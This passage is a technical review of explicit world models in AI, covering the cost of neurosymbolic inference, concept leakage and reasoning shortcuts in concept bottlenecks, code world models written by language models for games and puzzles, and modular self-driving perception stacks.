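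DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling its rules into a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications that it can reuse with new probabilities for each example. Such circuits used to run slowly because their irregular connections are poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs). *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) rearranges them into layers that a GPU can evaluate in parallel. For one-digit sums, this cut one pass through the training data from 242 seconds to 1.3. In a pathfinding task on a game map, evaluating a circuit with over a million nodes took less time than running the neural network.

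However fast the hardware, the circuits still grow quickly with the number of digits. The circuit has 776 nodes for one-digit sums, 12,660 for two-digit sums, and 1,015,867 for three-digit sums.

Other systems speed up the logic program itself. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs whole programs on GPUs and was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, an earlier system, across eight applications. One application determines whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image. A vision network estimates which neighbouring parts of the image a line connects, and a short program searches for a path between the dots. This approach was right 87% of the time, compared with 71% for a purely neural method. Lobster cut the training time for this application only from 41 hours to 32, even though it keeps just the most likely path between any two points instead of adding up all of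 them. *XLOG* (2026) also uses GPUs to compile and evaluate the circuits.

DPNL, a method from Valentin and colleagues, avoids building the full circuit by fixing one concept at a time and checking whether the answer is already certain. Suppose two two-digit numbers should add up to 63. If the search has fixed their last digits as 8 and 6, the sum must end in 4, so the search can discard all 100 combinations of first digits at once.

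The search can also stop early and still give a guaranteed range for the probability. If it has confirmed combinations with a total probability of 0.40 and ruled out others with a total of 0.50, the true probability is between 0.40 and 0.50.

In their tests, DeepProbLog handled two-digit numbers but ran out of time on three-digit ones. DPNL reasoned exactly on numbers of up to four digits, where its accuracy was 83% and each training example took about six seconds of reasoning. For eight digits, the only version of DPNL that finished was the one that stops early, which averaged 72% with very large differences between runs. A-NeSI, which trains a second neural network to estimate the probabilities, averaged 70% in less than a hundredth of the reasoning time, but it doesn't give a guaranteed range for those probabilities. It has also done much better on four-digit numbers with longer training,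 so these results are a poor guide to the highest accuracy each method can reach.

Marra and colleagues argue that neurosymbolic methods can scale. They cite work on protein design that replaces the overall total with many small local calculations during training and uses an exact solver only for the final prediction. This allowed training on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids, although the local calculations only approximate the full one.

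A method can need far less computation if it exploits the structure of the problem. In long addition, only a carry of 0 or 1 passes from one column to the next. A program could therefore work from right to left, keeping only the probability of each carry, and get the exact answer by considering at most 200 combinations per column. For eight-digit numbers, that is at most 1,600 combinations instead of 10¹⁶. But whoever writes the program has to know about carries, and most problems outside arithmetic do not divide so easily into steps.

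## Do the concepts in the bottleneck keep their intended meaning?

A network trained to give correct answers, and sometimes correct concept values, can often do well on both while using a variable named "red light" for something other than red lights. In concept leakage, a concept's value carries information about the answer beyond what its name covers. In a reasoning shortcut, the network assigns the wrong concepts to its inputs but still gets the right answers. Passing on yes-or-no concept values instead of exact probabilities greatly reduces leakage. Shortcuts are harder to remove, because they can occur even with yes-or-no values, unlimited data and correct rules.

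### Information hidden in a probability

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* using images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s and had equal numbers of odd and even digits. They first trained a network to output the probabilities of "is 4" and "is 5", although the correct answer to both was "no" for every image. Then they froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities. The second network should have done no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

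The probabilities were useful because they varied slightly from image to image. A network's confidence in a concept depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no". In a hypothetical example, one image might get 0.001 for "is 4" and another 0.003. A person would read both as "no", but the second network can use the difference as information about the image. In this experiment, the "is 4" output closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

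The first network finished training before the odd-even task began, so its training did not reward outputs that helped with that task. Training both parts together does. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers only. Those signs determine the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, so a model limited to the true signs can be right at most 75% of the time. With a small enough weight on the concept loss, the jointly trained bottleneck was right more than 90% of the time, and each of its two units also carried information about the third number. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not reliably fix this, because the unit did not consistently learn that concept.

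Leakage about the answer has a simple formal definition:

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

Here c is the true value of a concept, ĉ is the value in the bottleneck, y is the answer, and I (mutual information) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For "is 4", the right-hand side is zero, because c never changes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this kind of leakage from leakage between concepts, in which one concept's value carries extra information about another. Leakage between concepts can help a model correct its errors.

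### Yes-or-no values and separate training

Rounding each probability to "yes" or "no" erases the small differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the answer. The model was highly accurate with exact probabilities, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with rounded values, as it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* concludes that a bottleneck cannot leak if the model rounds its concepts and learns them separately from the task.

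Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic about rounding. They made meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random places and recording which side each image fell on. With 100 of these concepts, a model could tell odd from even 78% of the time using the yes-or-no labels and 92% of the time using the learned probabilities.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The 78% comes from the true labels of the random concepts, so it involves no information beyond the concepts themselves. But it still means that accurate predictions from a long list of concepts are weak evidence that the concepts matter for the task, since enough yes-or-no facts of any kind can narrow down which image the network received.

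Independent training also limits leakage, because the inference layer never sees the network's probabilities during training, but it lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete lists are normal and that some leakage is therefore necessary. For example, a model without a concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless that information leaks through. He calls leakage benign if it makes the model more accurate and users' corrections still work. To encourage benign leakage, he trains the model to answer correctly even when all its concepts are set to their true values.

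Critics object that users of a leaky model cannot reconstruct its reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. This reply is only partly convincing, because a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list makes more mistakes, but a user can still recompute each of its answers from the concept values. The user cannot do this with a leaky model, because its answers also depend on information that the user cannot read.

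### Wrong digits, right sums

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that reasoning shortcuts can arise when training includes the final answers but not the concepts, as when DeepProbLog learned digits from their sums. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a small example with images of the digits 0 to 4 and four kinds of training sum:

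- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The first sum forces the network to read images of 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read images of 1 as 1. Let a, b and c be its readings of images of 2, 3 and 4. The other two sums require a + b = 5 and a + c = 6, so b = 5 − a and c = 6 − a. All three readings must lie between 0 and 4, so a can only be 2, 3 or 4.

| Reading | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | Result for 2 + 3 | Result for 2 + 4 | Result for 3 + 4 |
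|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, a = 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong, a = 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

A network with either wrong reading gets every training sum right, so more images of the same four sums would never reveal the mistake. It fails only on a new combination such as 3 + 4. Adding 3 + 4 = 7 to the training data would leave only the correct reading. Requiring the network to read different digits as different numbers would also work, because one wrong reading takes both 2 and 4 as 3, and the other takes both 1 and 3 as 1.

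This is the identifiability problem in a form that researchers can count. If c is the true set of concepts, α(c) is the set the network reports and g is the fixed rule, then

number of shortcuts = (number of maps α for which g(α(c)) = g(c) for every c in the training data) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 to exclude the correct map, so the digit example has 3 − 1 = 2 shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues use this formula to identify four things that affect the count: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, any extra requirements in the training objective, and the maps the network can learn.

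The last of these can make a large difference. Suppose each image shows two bits, and the answer is whether they differ. If the network processes both bits together, 16 mappings from the true bits to the predicted bits always give the right answer. One is the intended mapping, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If one network is applied to each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 for both bits.

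For many common designs, a count of zero guarantees that any model fitting the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer.

### Red lights and pedestrians

BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images, each labeled with the correct driving decision. In a simplified version, the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian would make the right decision every time, even if the training data covered every combination of the two. But its explanations would be wrong, because it would report a red light when the only reason to stop was a pedestrian.

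The confusion becomes dangerous when someone uses the same concepts with different rules. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance will drive on with people in the road. A formal check that the car always stops for pedestrians could miss the problem, because it would rely on the network's own "pedestrian" variable.

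The ambulance example is hypothetical, but Marconato and colleagues cite experiments in which trained models confused pedestrians with red lights. They say it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, though many studies have found them in benchmarks. Shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is to make correct decisions under the same rules and in familiar conditions.

Takemura and colleagues searched for alternative readings of 21 concepts in BDD-OIA and found 10,000, the limit of their search. They used only a few synthetic examples to represent the training data, so the full data set might rule out many of these readings.

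### When the network also learns the rules

In the digit and driving examples, the rules are fixed and correct. Most concept bottlenecks learn their inference layer as well as their concepts, so errors in the concepts and the rules can compensate for each other. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call such cases joint reasoning shortcuts in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025).

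In the main example, a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. The model can map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three kinds of pair, all of them correct. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which isn't a valid answer.

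Learning the rules can greatly increase the number of shortcuts. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the odd-even rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

They also prove when a model must recover both the concepts and the rules. As before, the image must determine the concepts, and the concepts must determine the answer. The inference layer must also gain nothing by spreading probability over concept values that lead to different answers. If these conditions hold and no joint shortcut assigns one definite set of concepts to each input, every model that fits the answers perfectly has the intended concepts and rules, up to reordering and relabelling.

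The experiments fit the theorem. The table compares DeepProbLog, which received the correct rule, with a concept bottleneck that had to learn the rule without concept labels. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect, computed after matching the learned concepts to the true ones as closely as possible.

| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | Rule given |
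| Sum of two digits | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Is the sum odd? | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | Rule given |
| Is the sum odd? | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Classifying CLEVR scenes | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | Rule given |
| Classifying CLEVR scenes | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The first task has no shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately, and most methods learned it well. The other two tasks have many shortcuts, and all six methods tested on the odd-even task and all three tested on the CLEVR scenes scored at least 0.90 on answers but below 0.50 on concepts. Most of them merged digits or objects that should have stayed separate, probably because a simpler set of concepts was enough for the task.

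Concept labels did not fully solve the problem either. The researchers trained a bottleneck on the three kinds of pair and tested it on even digits followed by odd ones. It scored 0.01 on the new pairs without extra labels and 0.40 with every concept labelled. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the inference layer on the true concepts paired with the correct answers. Perfect concepts are therefore not enough if several rules fit the training data.

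### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are still the most direct remedy. Marconato and colleagues report that these labels prevent all shortcuts in several digit tasks and in two benchmarks based on simple shapes, but not in BDD-OIA. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, or about 2 million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts.

A version that needs less manual labelling uses a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes and classifies new inputs by their similarity to them. It had the same pattern of success and failure. It works only if examples of the same concept lie close together in the network's internal space. Using labels from a vision-language model reduces manual labelling further but introduces errors.

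Takemura and colleagues measured how many meanings someone would have to fix by hand. They repeatedly searched for a remaining shortcut and fixed the meaning of one output that the shortcut got wrong. The digit example needed only one fix, but BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each output, so the rules saved no labelling there. Their method does not always find the smallest number of fixes.

Training on several tasks at once can substitute for some concept labels. In the digit example, if the network must also predict the product of each pair, it can no longer read 2 and 3 as 4 and 1, because their product is 6, or read 2 and 4 both as 3, because their product is 8. A poorly chosen extra task can leave shortcuts in place. If the training sums are 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and the extra task is to predict which digit in each pair is larger, the network can still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6.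 Each extra task also needs its own labels, and researchers have no general method for finding a set of tasks that removes every shortcut.

Reconstruction needs no labels because it trains the network to redraw the input from its concepts. This is difficult if the network reads two different digits as the same one, so reconstruction would penalize both wrong solutions in the digit example. But it cannot detect a swap, such as reading every 1 as 2 and every 2 as 1. It also requires an extra network to do the drawing, and redrawing a whole street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit.

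Bortolotti and colleagues found that neither reconstruction nor spreading the network's predictions more evenly over the concepts improved the concepts or the rules on the odd-even task. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of one image the same concepts and different images different ones, made the network merge concepts less often but did not improve the concepts or the rules either.

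One-to-one constraints also prevent merging, and they are easy to add when each output should match exactly one concept. Takemura and colleagues found that these constraints removed every shortcut in two of eight benchmarks and reduced the number from 35 to 1 in another digit task. But thousands remained in the two benchmarks with simple shapes, and at least 10,000 in each of the two driving benchmarks. A one-to-one constraint cannot prevent a network from swapping "pedestrian" and "red light", because each output still matches exactly one concept. Searching for shortcuts took less than a second on each benchmark, so designers can do it before training a network, but in general, proving that none exist can be very hard.

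When shortcuts remain, a model can at least indicate which concepts are uncertain. The bears method trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, and encourages them to use different concepts while giving the same answers. One network might classify a pedestrian as a pedestrian and another as a red light. Averaging their predictions would give each concept a probability of 0.5, while all the networks would still classify green lights the same way. Users would then know which concepts to distrust and which to label first.

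The average has to preserve the connection between the two concepts. A model that treated them as independent would assign a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to there being neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so it would give "go" some probability even though every network in the group predicts "stop". NeSyDM avoids this with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matches or improves on bears in the quality of uncertainty estimates and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

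These methods do not correct the concepts, and they can reduce accuracy. When Bortolotti and colleagues adapted bears to models that learn their own rules, its answers on simple digit sums scored only 0.76, though the task has no shortcuts.

### A computer inside the simulation

The same problem arises in a thought experiment with a much richer ontology. Suppose researchers want a predictor whose world model they can inspect. They write a program that simulates atoms and molecules using quantum chemistry, and require the predictor to use it. The predictor can choose only the starting arrangement of the atoms and a set of bridging laws, which translate each simulated state into a predicted observation. The researchers hope that the simulated atoms will correspond to atoms in the world. They could then find diamonds by looking for carbon atoms in the right pattern, and specify a goal in those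 terms.

But simulated atoms can form a computer. A search for accurate predictions could therefore settle on a starting arrangement that contains a computer running some other model of the world, with bridging laws that read the predictions from its output. The simulation would still follow the laws of chemistry and its predictions could be excellent, but its atoms would be parts of the simulated computer. Any diamonds in the world would appear only as data in that computer's memory, in a format nobody chose.

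The search might well select this solution. Simulating every atom on a planet is extremely wasteful, and the chemistry program leaves out gravity. A simulated computer could model gravity and use rougher approximations where detail did not matter, so it could predict more accurately with less computation.

This is a theoretical argument, and the search it describes would need an impossible amount of computing power. Designers might also find a way to rule out simulated computers, although other unintended arrangements could remain. The argument is strongest for ontologies rich enough to describe almost anything. A list of ten yes-or-no findings about a knee cannot contain a simulated computer, though its entries can be swapped or merged.

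Some built-in structures cannot be misused in this way. A convolutional layer, for example, applies the same filter at every position in an image, so it detects the same thing in the same way everywhere, whatever the filter's parameters are. But this guarantee covers only how the layer treats position and does not determine what the filter detects.

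## Can a language model write and use an explicit world model?

People wrote most of the explicit rules in the systems described so far, from the braking rule at the junction to the program that answers questions about cubes and spheres. Large language models can now write such rules as computer code. They can write a working model of a board game or a simple puzzle game from a few examples, and a planner can then use that model to look ahead. But a program can match every example and still be wrong about situations the examples don't cover, and the strongest language models may not need the program.

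### A box in a corridor

Suppose an agent can move left or right along a corridor of six cells, and its goal is to get a box to cell 6. The language model decides to describe each situation by two numbers, the agent's cell and the box's cell. The agent moves right twice and records the results:

- (1, 3), right → (2, 3)
- (2, 3), right → (3, 4)

The language model's first program covers only the agent's own movement:

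```
def step(agent, box, action):
    if action == "right" and agent < 6:
        agent = agent + 1
    return agent, box
```

A checking program replays the record. The first move gives (2, 3), which is correct. The second gives (3, 3), but the record has (3, 4). The language model receives this mismatch and adds a rule for pushing:

```
def step(agent, box, action):
    if action == "right" and agent < 6:
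        agent = agent + 1
        if agent == box:
            box = box + 1
    return agent, box
```

The repaired program reproduces both moves. A planner can now try sequences of moves inside the program before the real agent acts. From (3, 4), moving right twice leads to (4, 5) and then (5, 6), which puts the box in cell 6. The real agent then makes these moves, and any move whose result the program predicted wrongly becomes a new test.

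The rule "if the agent is in cell 2 and the box is in cell 3, move the box to cell 4" would have passed the same check but been useless for planning the next push. The repaired program is better, but it still predicts (6, 7) when the agent moves right from (5, 6), although the corridor has no cell 7. The record can't show this error until the agent pushes the box against the wall.

### Board games from written rules

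An early system of this kind, WorldCoder (2024), keeps several candidate programs and chooses partly at random which one the language model should improve next. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that WorldCoder was tested on two grid-world tasks and on transferring knowledge between variants of the same task.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) extended the approach to two-player games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five matches. It wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next position and determine the result. The researchers turned every recorded move into a set of automatic tests and gave the model the error messages from failed tests until all of them passed or it had been called 500 times. For five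 games without hidden information, the programs passed after an average of 2 to 17 calls and then correctly predicted at least 99.9% of moves in new matches.

A standard planner, Monte Carlo tree search, chose each move by running 1,000 simulations inside the program, concentrating on promising moves. The researchers compared this agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and with the same planner running on the game's true code. They invented two of the games in the table, so the language model could not have seen the code for those games in training. The results combine games in which the agent moved first with games in which it moved second.

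| Game | Wins against Gemini, out of 200 | Wins by forfeit | Won against true code | Lost against true code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5, with 195 draws | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Connect four | 200 | 3 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Invented tic-tac-toe variant | 182 | 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Invented chess variant | 200 | 189 | 33.5% | 30% |

A player who fails to give a legal move forfeits the game. All the backgammon wins and most of the chess wins were forfeits. Avoiding illegal moves is an advantage of having the rules as code, but these wins are not evidence of better planning. Connect four is much better evidence, because the agent won 197 games without a forfeit.

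Lehrach and colleagues describe their agent and the planner with the true code as "similarly good". That is wrong for backgammon, where the agent lost more than nine games in ten even though its programs predicted 99.93% of test moves correctly. Rare errors in the programs could explain the losses, but the win rates alone are not enough to establish the cause.

Games with hidden cards also need a function that guesses the hidden state from what a player has seen. The programs matched or beat Gemini in four of five such games but did badly at gin rummy, which has an intricate scoring procedure. After 500 calls, the gin rummy programs predicted only about 75% of moves in new games correctly. Guessing the hidden state became harder when the training records no longer revealed it. In a bargaining game, the guesses then agreed with everything the players saw in the training games, but with only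 67% of what they saw in new games.

The researchers also used the finished programs to train small networks that could play without searching. They trained the networks inside the programs for 10 million steps. In games without hidden information, these networks usually lost to the planner.

### A rare rule that decides games

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied how a program can pass its tests and still play badly. He added a tie-break to a small board game, so that the pieces left on the board decide the winner when the game reaches its move limit. The tie-break decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

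A program without the tie-break could match every recorded move, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner examined. But an agent without the tie-break won only 40.4% of 4,800 games against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules. The planner steers towards positions where the tie-break matters, while random games seldom reach them.

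If a rule matters in a share r of random games, the chance that N recorded games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. If missing it lowers the win rate by c, the average harm is

harm = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here c is 0.091 and r is 0.025. Five recorded games would have an 88% chance of missing the tie-break, for an average harm of 0.08. With 200 games, that chance falls to 0.6%.

When the written rules left out the tie-break, neither GPT-5.4 nor a smaller version worked it out from examples, even ones chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models he tested translate rules into code but do not infer missing ones. This may not hold for agents that can run their own experiments. Such agents have since learned whole games without written rules.

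Testing programs on skilled play catches more of these errors. In another small game, a faulty function for guessing the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the agent using it lost every game. Replacing one random game with a game played by a trusted planner exposed four errors. This method requires a planner that already plays well, which designers will not have for an unfamiliar environment.

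### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games in which the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and receives no rules, list of objects or stated goal. It scores higher for completing levels in fewer actions, relative to people playing for the first time. Simulated actions don't count towards the score, so an accurate program of the game should help.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program to predict the next state and draw the resulting picture. A replay check compares every cell of each drawn picture with the recorded one. The agent also receives repeated prompts to replace special cases with general rules, which would discourage a rule like the one about cells 2 and 3 in the corridor. A separate program carries out the agent's plan and stops at the first wrong prediction.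 With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41%.

The agent also has to invent its own vocabulary. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) point out in *OPINE-World* that earlier systems such as WorldCoder and PoE-World (2025) relied on a symbolic description supplied in advance. Their agent writes a function that turns each picture into objects with types and properties, and revises the function as it learns. It keeps hypotheses too vague to program as notes in English.

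OPINE-World also counts what happens when each action affects each type of object. If the game is deterministic, mixed results suggest that the vocabulary is missing a distinction. Suppose the agent has pushed boxes eight times, and four moved while four stayed put. The system gives such a group a priority for further testing:

priority = 1 − (count of the most common outcome)/(1 + number of observations)

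The priority is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. If the language model adds the property "has a wall behind it", the pushes split into two groups of four, each with consistent results, and the priority of each group is 1 − 4/5 = 0.20.

OPINE-World solved 21 games and scored 84% with GPT-5.5, and solved 20 and scored 78% with Claude Opus 4.8. Removing the counts and the exploration they guide lowered the score by 20 points.

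However, its replay check compares predicted objects with the objects that the agent's own function extracts. If that function left out a small bar showing the remaining moves, the program could leave it out too and still pass. Rodionov's check would catch the omission because the program has to reproduce the whole picture, but reproducing every detail can also waste effort on ones that don't matter.

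In both systems, the candidate concepts come from the language model's implicit knowledge. This helps when a new game contains familiar things such as walls and keys, but it can mislead the agent. In an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ARC Prize found that agents sometimes applied an unsuitable idea from a familiar game.

### Is the program necessary?

The best evidence on this comes from a follow-up experiment in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), which compared four versions of Rodionov's agent. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third added prompts to simplify it, and the fourth added the replay checks and ready-made templates. All four could run temporary code at any time. The table gives their scores on the 25 public games.

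| Language model and effort | Text only | With program | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program improved the score in only one of the four rows. The version with replay checks always scored highest, but sometimes only narrowly. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as the text-only version. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the small differences could be due to chance.

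With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, against a human baseline of 17,135. The version with replay checks needed 7,758 actions but used more than three times as many tokens. The program reduced the number of actions a strong agent needed, but the agent could finish the games without it. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, so its training data may include material about them.

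A large part of OPINE-World's improvement probably comes from giving the model files, tools and the ability to run code. Courtis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 0.5% on its own, while Rodionov's text-only agent scored 58.9% with the same model and effort, though under different test conditions.

The program is also not a true bottleneck in Rodionov's experiment, because the agent can choose an action without consulting it. An engineer who reads the program will learn what the agent wrote about the game, but not necessarily why it chose a particular action. In the board games, the planner searched only inside the program, so it had to use the program to choose a move.

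### A fixed vocabulary for repairing factories

Designers can instead fix the vocabulary and let the language model fill in the facts and rules. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated factories in the video game Factorio. Each factory has a hidden fault, and the agent has a limited number of turns to find and repair it using old maintenance records.

The designers specify types such as "machine" and "storage", relations such as "feeds", readings such as the amount in stock, and the forms a rule may take. Suppose an old record describes a machine that stopped because its storage was empty and nothing was arriving, then restarted after a refill. The language model can propose a general rule that refilling the storage repairs a machine that stopped under those conditions. A symbolic verifier then checks that the rule uses the permitted terms and that the cited record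 supports it.

When another machine stops, the language model may propose the same explanation. The verifier marks each condition in the explanation as true, false or unknown. If the storage is empty but nobody has checked for incoming material, the explanation is still unconfirmed, and the agent can inspect the supply. The verifier then confirms the explanation if nothing is arriving, which supports a refill, or rejects it if material is arriving.

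The strongest competitor in these tests was IfR, in which the language model writes its rules in ordinary English. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning mode off.

| Factory size | Repaired by OntoAct | Repaired by IfR | Failed repairs per task, OntoAct | Failed repairs per task, IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

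The difference remained with a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. OntoAct repaired all 36 medium factories, while IfR still repaired two thirds. On a separate set of household tasks, OntoAct completed 132 of 134, and a competing method that turns learned rules into code completed 129 with about twice as many calls to the language model.

Lee and colleagues did not test OntoAct without its fixed vocabulary or without its verifier, so the results cannot show how much either contributed. They also designed the factory benchmark themselves. Their records suggest that the verifier was useful. Of the 241 proposed repairs it rejected because the evidence contradicted them, 233 targeted the wrong part of the factory.

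The verifier can enforce only the rules that the language model has learned. In a survival game, a learned rule about the materials needed covered 159 of the agent's commands, and all of them met the requirement. Another 622 commands had no such rule, and 363 of them failed to meet the actual requirement. OntoAct can also carry out a rejected action once it reaches its limit on proposals, so it can break even a learned rule. The language model also cannot write a rule for a fault that involves something outside the designers' vocabulary. The researchers leave learning new vocabulary to future work.

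### An ontology in the prompt

Many business systems put the ontology into the language model's prompt. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a commercial platform that does this with definitions of job roles, industry terms and workflows. The platform also uses the ontology to limit which tools the model can see, but it does not check the model's answers against the definitions. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that an agent can receive perfect context and still break the rules in its output.

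In 1,800 runs with three language models, agents with the ontology used business metrics more accurately and kept to their assigned roles better than agents without it. The benefit was about twice as large for Vietnamese industries as for English-language ones, probably because the models knew less about the Vietnamese industries. We would expect this if the ontology works as a reference text, which could improve the models' answers even if they don't compute those answers from its concepts. The first author is affiliated with the platform, so independent tests would be valuable.

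### Exact records and noisy ones

Nearly all the evidence for programs as world models comes from environments with exact observations. The board games give the complete position, and each cell in ARC-AGI-3 has one colour. OntoAct receives its readings as text, and its designers wrote the code that interprets them. Under these conditions, a single mismatch between prediction and observation is good evidence that a rule is wrong or missing.

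A camera image of a road junction doesn't give such a clear signal. Rain, shadows and sensor noise would change thousands of pixels from one frame to the next, so even a correct program would fail a test that required an exact match. A looser test would have to specify which differences matter. If a vision network first turned the image into a list of cars and lights, the list would include the network's mistakes, and the language model might then change a correct rule to fit a misread traffic light.

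## What happens when self-driving cars use an explicit model of the road?

Self-driving cars are the largest test so far of an explicit state built from noisy sensor data. Early designs planned from that state alone, while most newer ones also give the planner learned features that have no assigned names. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, still produces an explicit description of the road, but says it uses the description to check the car's plans, run simulations and supply training signals.

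### Boxes, tracks and lanes

The traditional design, called a modular stack, has three stages:

1. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the road. Each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian gets a box with a position, size, heading and class. A track links the boxes of one object over time, which gives its speed. The description also includes lanes and traffic lights.
2. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds.
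3. Planning chooses a path and speed from the description and the forecasts, without access to the images.

This is a hard bottleneck like the 13 numbers in DeepDriving, but the list is much longer. Separate teams can build and debug each stage. But according to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), information gets lost between stages, errors accumulate, and each stage is trained for its own target instead of for good driving.

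If perception gets a moving car's heading wrong by 10 degrees and prediction extends that heading for 20 metres, the forecast will be about 3.5 metres off to one side, roughly the width of a lane. The planner may then brake for a car that is staying in its own lane. A perception network trained only on boxes would get the same penalty for making this error on a parked car that doesn't affect the route.

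### A police officer's hand signal

Better perception can reduce these errors, but it cannot supply information that the description has no field for. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. A typical entry for the officer might read "pedestrian, 15 metres ahead, 1.8 metres tall, facing us, not moving". This entry is the same whether the officer is waving the car through or holding up a palm to stop it, so the planner has to do the same thing in both cases.

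Designers could add a variable for hand signals and label thousands of examples. They would then need more variables for a pedestrian's glance at the car, or for a cyclist looking over one shoulder before turning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a rarer case, in which a vehicle ahead is on fire. The lanes may be clear, so nothing in a list of boxes and lanes would cause the planner to turn around.

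### From camera to path

An end-to-end network, like ALVINN in 1989, turns sensor data into a path or steering command without a hand-designed description in between. If officers' gestures affect what drivers do in the training data, the network can learn to respond to the gestures without anyone defining a variable for them.

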